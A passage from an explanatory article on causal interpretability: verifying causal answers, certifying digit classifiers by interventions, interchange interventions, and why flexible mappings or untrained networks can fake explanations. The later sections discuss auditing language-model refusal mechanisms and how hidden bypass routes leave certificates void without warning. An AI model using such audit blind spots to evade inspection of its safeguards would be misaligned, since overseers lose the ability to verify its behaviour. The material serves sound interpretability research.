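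The comparison somewhat favors CALVER because, on this benchmark, the program that selects an answer applies the same rule as the program that grades it. In a fairer test, the model had to work out the graph from written descriptions while the graders kept the true one hidden. With naturalistic stories, CALVER was right 50.9% of the time and voting was right 33.3% of the time. When the text stated the causal links clearly, extracting one graph and solving the problem exactly worked better, scoring 92.8% on a separate set of such texts compared with 83.7% for CALVER.

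These results come from models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may need less help. But the program would still check only whether an answer follows from a graph. When a problem is described in writing, the model must supply the graph itself, and the program has nothing else to compare the answer with. If the model leaves out a confounder, an answer that fails to adjust for it can pass all six checks.

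## Digit classifiers: verifying what a network computes

The program that checked language models' answers had nothing to compare the models' causal graphs with. But claims about how a network computes its answers can be checked by experimenting on the network itself, and work on small image classifiers shows how much such experiments can establish.

In an experiment published in September 2026, Khanzadeh and colleagues made images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink. The first digit is a pointer. A small pointer (0 to 4) selects the left of the other two digits, and a large one (5 to 9) selects the right. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, a pointer of 7 followed by 2 and 9 selects the 9, so the label is 1.

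In the training images, large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green, so colour alone was enough to get every label right. In the coloured digits used to test IRM, by contrast, colour matched the label only most of the time.

The researchers trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 of these images, and the networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits. A rule that uses only colour differs from those labels for 26.6% of the same edits, so the networks had almost certainly learned to classify by colour.

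The table shows how often the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on edited images.

| Training images | Colour always tracks size | 1 digit in 100 has a random colour | 1 digit in 10 has a random colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

More data helped only when the data included some exceptions. As with the underspecified networks for eye disease, the held-out score could not show which rule a network had learned.

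### Eliminating candidates by experiment

Khanzadeh and colleagues' method for finding out is easiest to follow with a single digit in pure red or green ink. Suppose a network classifies the digit as large or small, and the records contain only large red digits and small green ones. Four simple causal models fit these records perfectly:

| The network relies on | Small green | Large red | Large green (never seen) | Small red (never seen) |
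|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | small | large | large | small |
| Colour | small | large | small | large |
| Both ("large" needs a large shape and red ink) | small | large | small | small |
| Either ("large" needs only one of them) | small | large | large | large |

The method works as follows:

1. **Keep every candidate model that fits the records.**
2. **Find a permitted intervention on which some of the candidates disagree.** By default this is the cheapest one, where the cost measures how far the edited image departs from the original.
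3. **Run it on the real network** and discard every candidate that predicted a different result.
4. **Repeat until no permitted intervention separates any of the remaining candidates.**

Suppose we change the ink of a red 7 to green. "Shape" and "either" predict that the network will output "large", while "colour" and "both" predict "small". The network outputs "small", which leaves "colour" and "both". These two make different predictions for a red 2, so the next step is to swap the 7 for a 2 and keep the ink red. The network outputs "large", which leaves only "colour". Testing a green 2 is unnecessary because all four candidates predict "small".

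If the true model is among the initial candidates, the method never discards it, because it always predicts the network's answer correctly. Once the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention, they must therefore agree with the true model too. This agreement is a certificate that their predictions are correct, and an auditor can check it without knowing which candidate is true.

The method can stop with more than one candidate left. If the auditor may only recolour the digit, it stops after the first experiment with "colour" and "both" remaining. Each of these candidates predicts the right answer for a green 7, so the certificate for recolouring is sound, but it doesn't cover a red 2.

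### Why observational data cannot give a certificate

No method that learns from observational data alone can provide this guarantee when some combinations never occur in the data. This follows from Khanzadeh and colleagues' lower bound on errors, described in the first section.

The red 7 illustrates the proof. The shape and colour models produce identical records, so an auditor who has only the records must make the same predictions whichever model is true. Of the three possible edits, the models disagree on the green 7 and the red 2 and agree on the green 2. Any prediction for a green 7 or a red 2 is wrong under one of the models. The auditor's error rates under the two models must therefore add up to at least 2/3, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more, which is half the rate at which the models disagree.

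With three digits in pure red or green, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues calculated that, for any candidate an auditor picks using the records, some network fits the records but differs from the candidate's predictions on at least 36% of the edits that change one or two variables. This limit disappears if the missing combinations sometimes occur, which is why the networks in the right-hand column of the first table improved with more data.

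### What certification cost

For the main test, the researchers built 18 networks whose internal structure they knew. Each digit goes through its own small network, which outputs a single number. A router then uses the pointer's number to select the left or the right digit's number, which determines the output. The auditor knows this layout but not how each number depends on shape and colour.

The ink in this test could be any shade between green and red, so infinitely many candidates fit the records. An optimisation program determined whether any two of them could still differ by more than 0.05 in the network's output probability.

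Fifteen of the networks followed the assumed layout. When the total colour change was limited to half the scale from green to red, each image had about 212 permitted interventions, and the method needed an average of 13.6 of them to issue a certificate. The researchers checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every certificate for those images was correct, in 1,728 runs. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong, because the network did not behave as they guaranteed.

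The networks trained on images where colour always tracked size relied on colour, but choosing by held-out accuracy alone would have favoured them. They scored 100% and took 7.6 interventions per image to certify, while the networks trained with random colours half the time scored 98.7% and took 21.1.

Each certificate covers only one image and a limited set of edits to it. The average of 13.6 interventions is for certifying recolouring alone, because swapping a digit counts as a change of twice the limit. When the researchers doubled the limit to include swaps, the average rose to 37.6 interventions out of about 757.

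Choosing the interventions actively greatly reduced the total change the edits made to the images. This total averaged 4.0 for the method, 5.3 for a random choice among interventions on which the candidates disagreed, and 33.9 for a random choice among all permitted interventions. Most of the reduction therefore came from skipping interventions on which the candidates agreed. In a larger version of the task with pure colours and 4,096 candidates, the method never needed more than about 12 interventions on average, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to distinguish 4,096 possibilities.

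This works best when a single experiment can rule out many models, as in Eslami's simulation with eight candidate models, described in the first section. There, setting a variable in the middle of the chain splits the eight models into groups of at most two, so a second experiment can always identify the true one. If each experiment could rule out only one model, finding the true one could take seven experiments, however well they were chosen.

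### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Researchers can test how a network behaves by editing images, but to test a claim about its internal workings, they also have to intervene inside it. The claim is usually a causal abstraction, which consists of a simple causal model and a mapping between the model's variables and parts of the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. A network receives four binary digits. A simple model of the task first checks whether the first two match, then whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. In the network, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their values are equal exactly when the first two digits match, so the mapping between network and model assigns the pair to the model's first check.

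An interchange intervention tests the mapping by copying an internal value from one run into another:

1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is 0.
2. Run it on 0, 1, 0, 1, where the first pair does not match, and record the values of the two hidden units.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite the two units with the recorded values.

According to the simple model, neither pair now matches, so the output should change to 1. If the output stays at 0, the mapping is wrong. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the network does what the simple model predicts. The copied values all come from real inputs, so the test does not force the units into states they would never reach.

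*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't show where a network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of units for each variable of the simple model. The four-digit example meets this definition, and so do the 15 digit classifiers, where each digit has its own unit.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

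The other three networks had a hidden bypass. They contained a unit for the pointer, as in the assumed layout, but the router used a separate network to process the pointer instead. The unit and the separate network gave the same output on every image in the records.

When the auditor could only edit images, the certificates for these networks were correct, because one of the candidates described the networks' behaviour accurately. But no candidate was right once the auditor could also set the pointer's unit directly, because they all predicted that changing the unit could change which digit the router selected, and it had no effect. At the larger of the two limits, 97% of the runs ended with a void certificate and no warning.

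A run with pure red and green ink shows how this happens. To test the left digit while the pointer was selecting the right one, the method flipped the pointer's unit. The output did not change, because the router did not use the unit. But every candidate included the assumption that the flip had worked, so the method treated the result as information about the left digit and certified the wrong rule for it.

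The method needs fewer experiments because it tests only where the candidates differ, so it cannot detect an error they all share. The nine estimates of the effect of job training had the same weakness, since they all assumed unconfoundedness.

Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend a separate round of random checks after the method stops. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the void certificates. Choosing interventions at random from the start did better, ruling out every candidate in 97% of runs, but it requires far more testing when one of the candidates is correct.

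The number of checks needed depends on how often the certificate is wrong. If it is wrong about 5% of the permitted interventions, it will pass 20 random checks about 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. An auditor would need about 60 checks to have a 95% chance of finding an error. A certificate that is wrong only very rarely will usually pass any practical number of checks.

Eslami also advises holding back some interventions for a final test, because a model can overfit the experiments used to select it. Even a perfect test shows agreement only on the interventions it allows. If two models agree on all of those, more data from the same interventions can't distinguish them, though allowing more interventions might.

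*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

### Several explanations for the same network

Khanzadeh and colleagues fixed the layout in advance. Researchers studying an ordinary network usually have to find both the simple model and its place in the network, and many different answers can pass the same tests.

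Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to search it exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

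The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

Second, they started from two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and searched for mappings from these formulas to places in the network where interchange interventions always gave the predicted results. They found 159, with at least one for each formula.

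Some of the ambiguity comes from turning a unit's value into a yes or a no. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, A and B, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit computes "A or B", and with a cut-off at 1.5, it computes "A and B". If other units compute whichever operation is missing, both interpretations fit the network's output.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

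Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour can use any explanation that reliably allows this. That is reasonable for the situations they tested. But an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know which explanation is right, because two explanations that locate the same operation in different units imply different effects from removing one of those units. Preferring the simplest explanation did not settle which was right in the researchers' experiments. They suggest stricter tests that also require a reason for leaving the rest of the network out of an explanation.

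The researchers used tiny networks and acknowledge that larger models trained on richer data might behave differently. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

In larger networks, a single unit often contributes to many concepts, and a concept can be spread over many units. Researchers therefore use a mapping that converts a layer's values into new coordinates. They copy some of the coordinates from one run to another, convert the result back and let the network finish its computation. They train the mapping to make the outputs match the simple model's predictions as often as possible, then measure how often they match on held-out inputs.

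The mapping is usually linear, which limits it to operations such as rotating the coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
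- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- Every layer can reach values that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

The second assumption explains most of the result. If every input produces a unique pattern in a layer, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from its pattern. It can then compute whatever the algorithm requires and supply values that make the rest of the network produce the right output. The match is perfect even though the mapping, rather than the network, performs the algorithm's computation.

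The researchers then showed that such mappings can be trained in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences that introduce two people, one of whom gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict that Juana receives it. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names.

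With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing, 100% of the time. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, a flexible enough mapping gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. On a version of Geiger and colleagues' matching task, flexible mappings reached over 80% even with an untrained network.

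This is a serious problem for interchange interventions, because a high score on held-out inputs can come entirely from the mapping. Several replies each partly address it.

Researchers can require the mapping to be linear. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's ability, as expected if the mappings were detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify the restriction formally, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. Other studies have found concepts that networks do not represent linearly, and a linear mapping could miss these.

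Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs that differ more from those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the flexible mapping failed. This suggests that it had partly memorised the names, and that the earlier held-out test was too easy. Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers should judge these explanations by how well they generalise and what they predict. They note that philosophers faced a similar problem in defining what it means for a physical system to run a program, because the definition becomes trivial if any mapping from physical states to the program's states counts.

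Researchers can also repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network. If an algorithm matches the untrained network as well as the trained one, the match is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, reports that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

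### What changes with a large language model

The digit classifiers were unusually easy to audit because each digit had its own unit and the researchers knew which one. In a large language model, they would first have to train a mapping to find the relevant variables, which would reintroduce the problem Sutter and colleagues found. Khanzadeh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

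The auditor of the digit classifiers also started with a complete set of candidates, because the auditor knew the layout and was unsure only about the use of shape and colour. Nobody has a comparable list of the computations that might lead a language model to refuse a request, and Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test. The certificate's guarantee holds only if the list includes the true explanation. A large model probably also has many more routes for information to bypass the part under study.

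The size of the search is another obstacle. The researchers could confirm that a certificate was correct by testing all 212 or so permitted edits to an image, but nobody can test every possible prompt. Even finding an intervention that separates two known candidates can take exponential time in the worst case, although this is manageable if each intervention may change only a few variables.

Researchers can still make narrower claims about language models, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusals to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. If the values in some layer predict whether a model will refuse, this supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. It does not show that the layer affects refusals, since an earlier part of the model could influence both. For example, in one set of bypass networks, the size of 99% of digits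 whose colour did not match their size could be read correctly from the pointer's unit, but the unit did not affect the output.

If changing the layer's values changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusals for the prompts and changes the researchers tried. This is not enough to call the layer the model's refusal mechanism, or to predict what it will do when someone invents a new way around the model's safeguards. A claim about one past conversation, such as that a particular change would have made the model refuse, is a different kind of claim and may not apply to any other prompt.

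According to the paper, researchers should state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions their claim covers, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. The auditor could fully answer all three questions for the digit classifiers. The third is the hardest to answer for a language model, because researchers can rule out only the explanations they have thought of.
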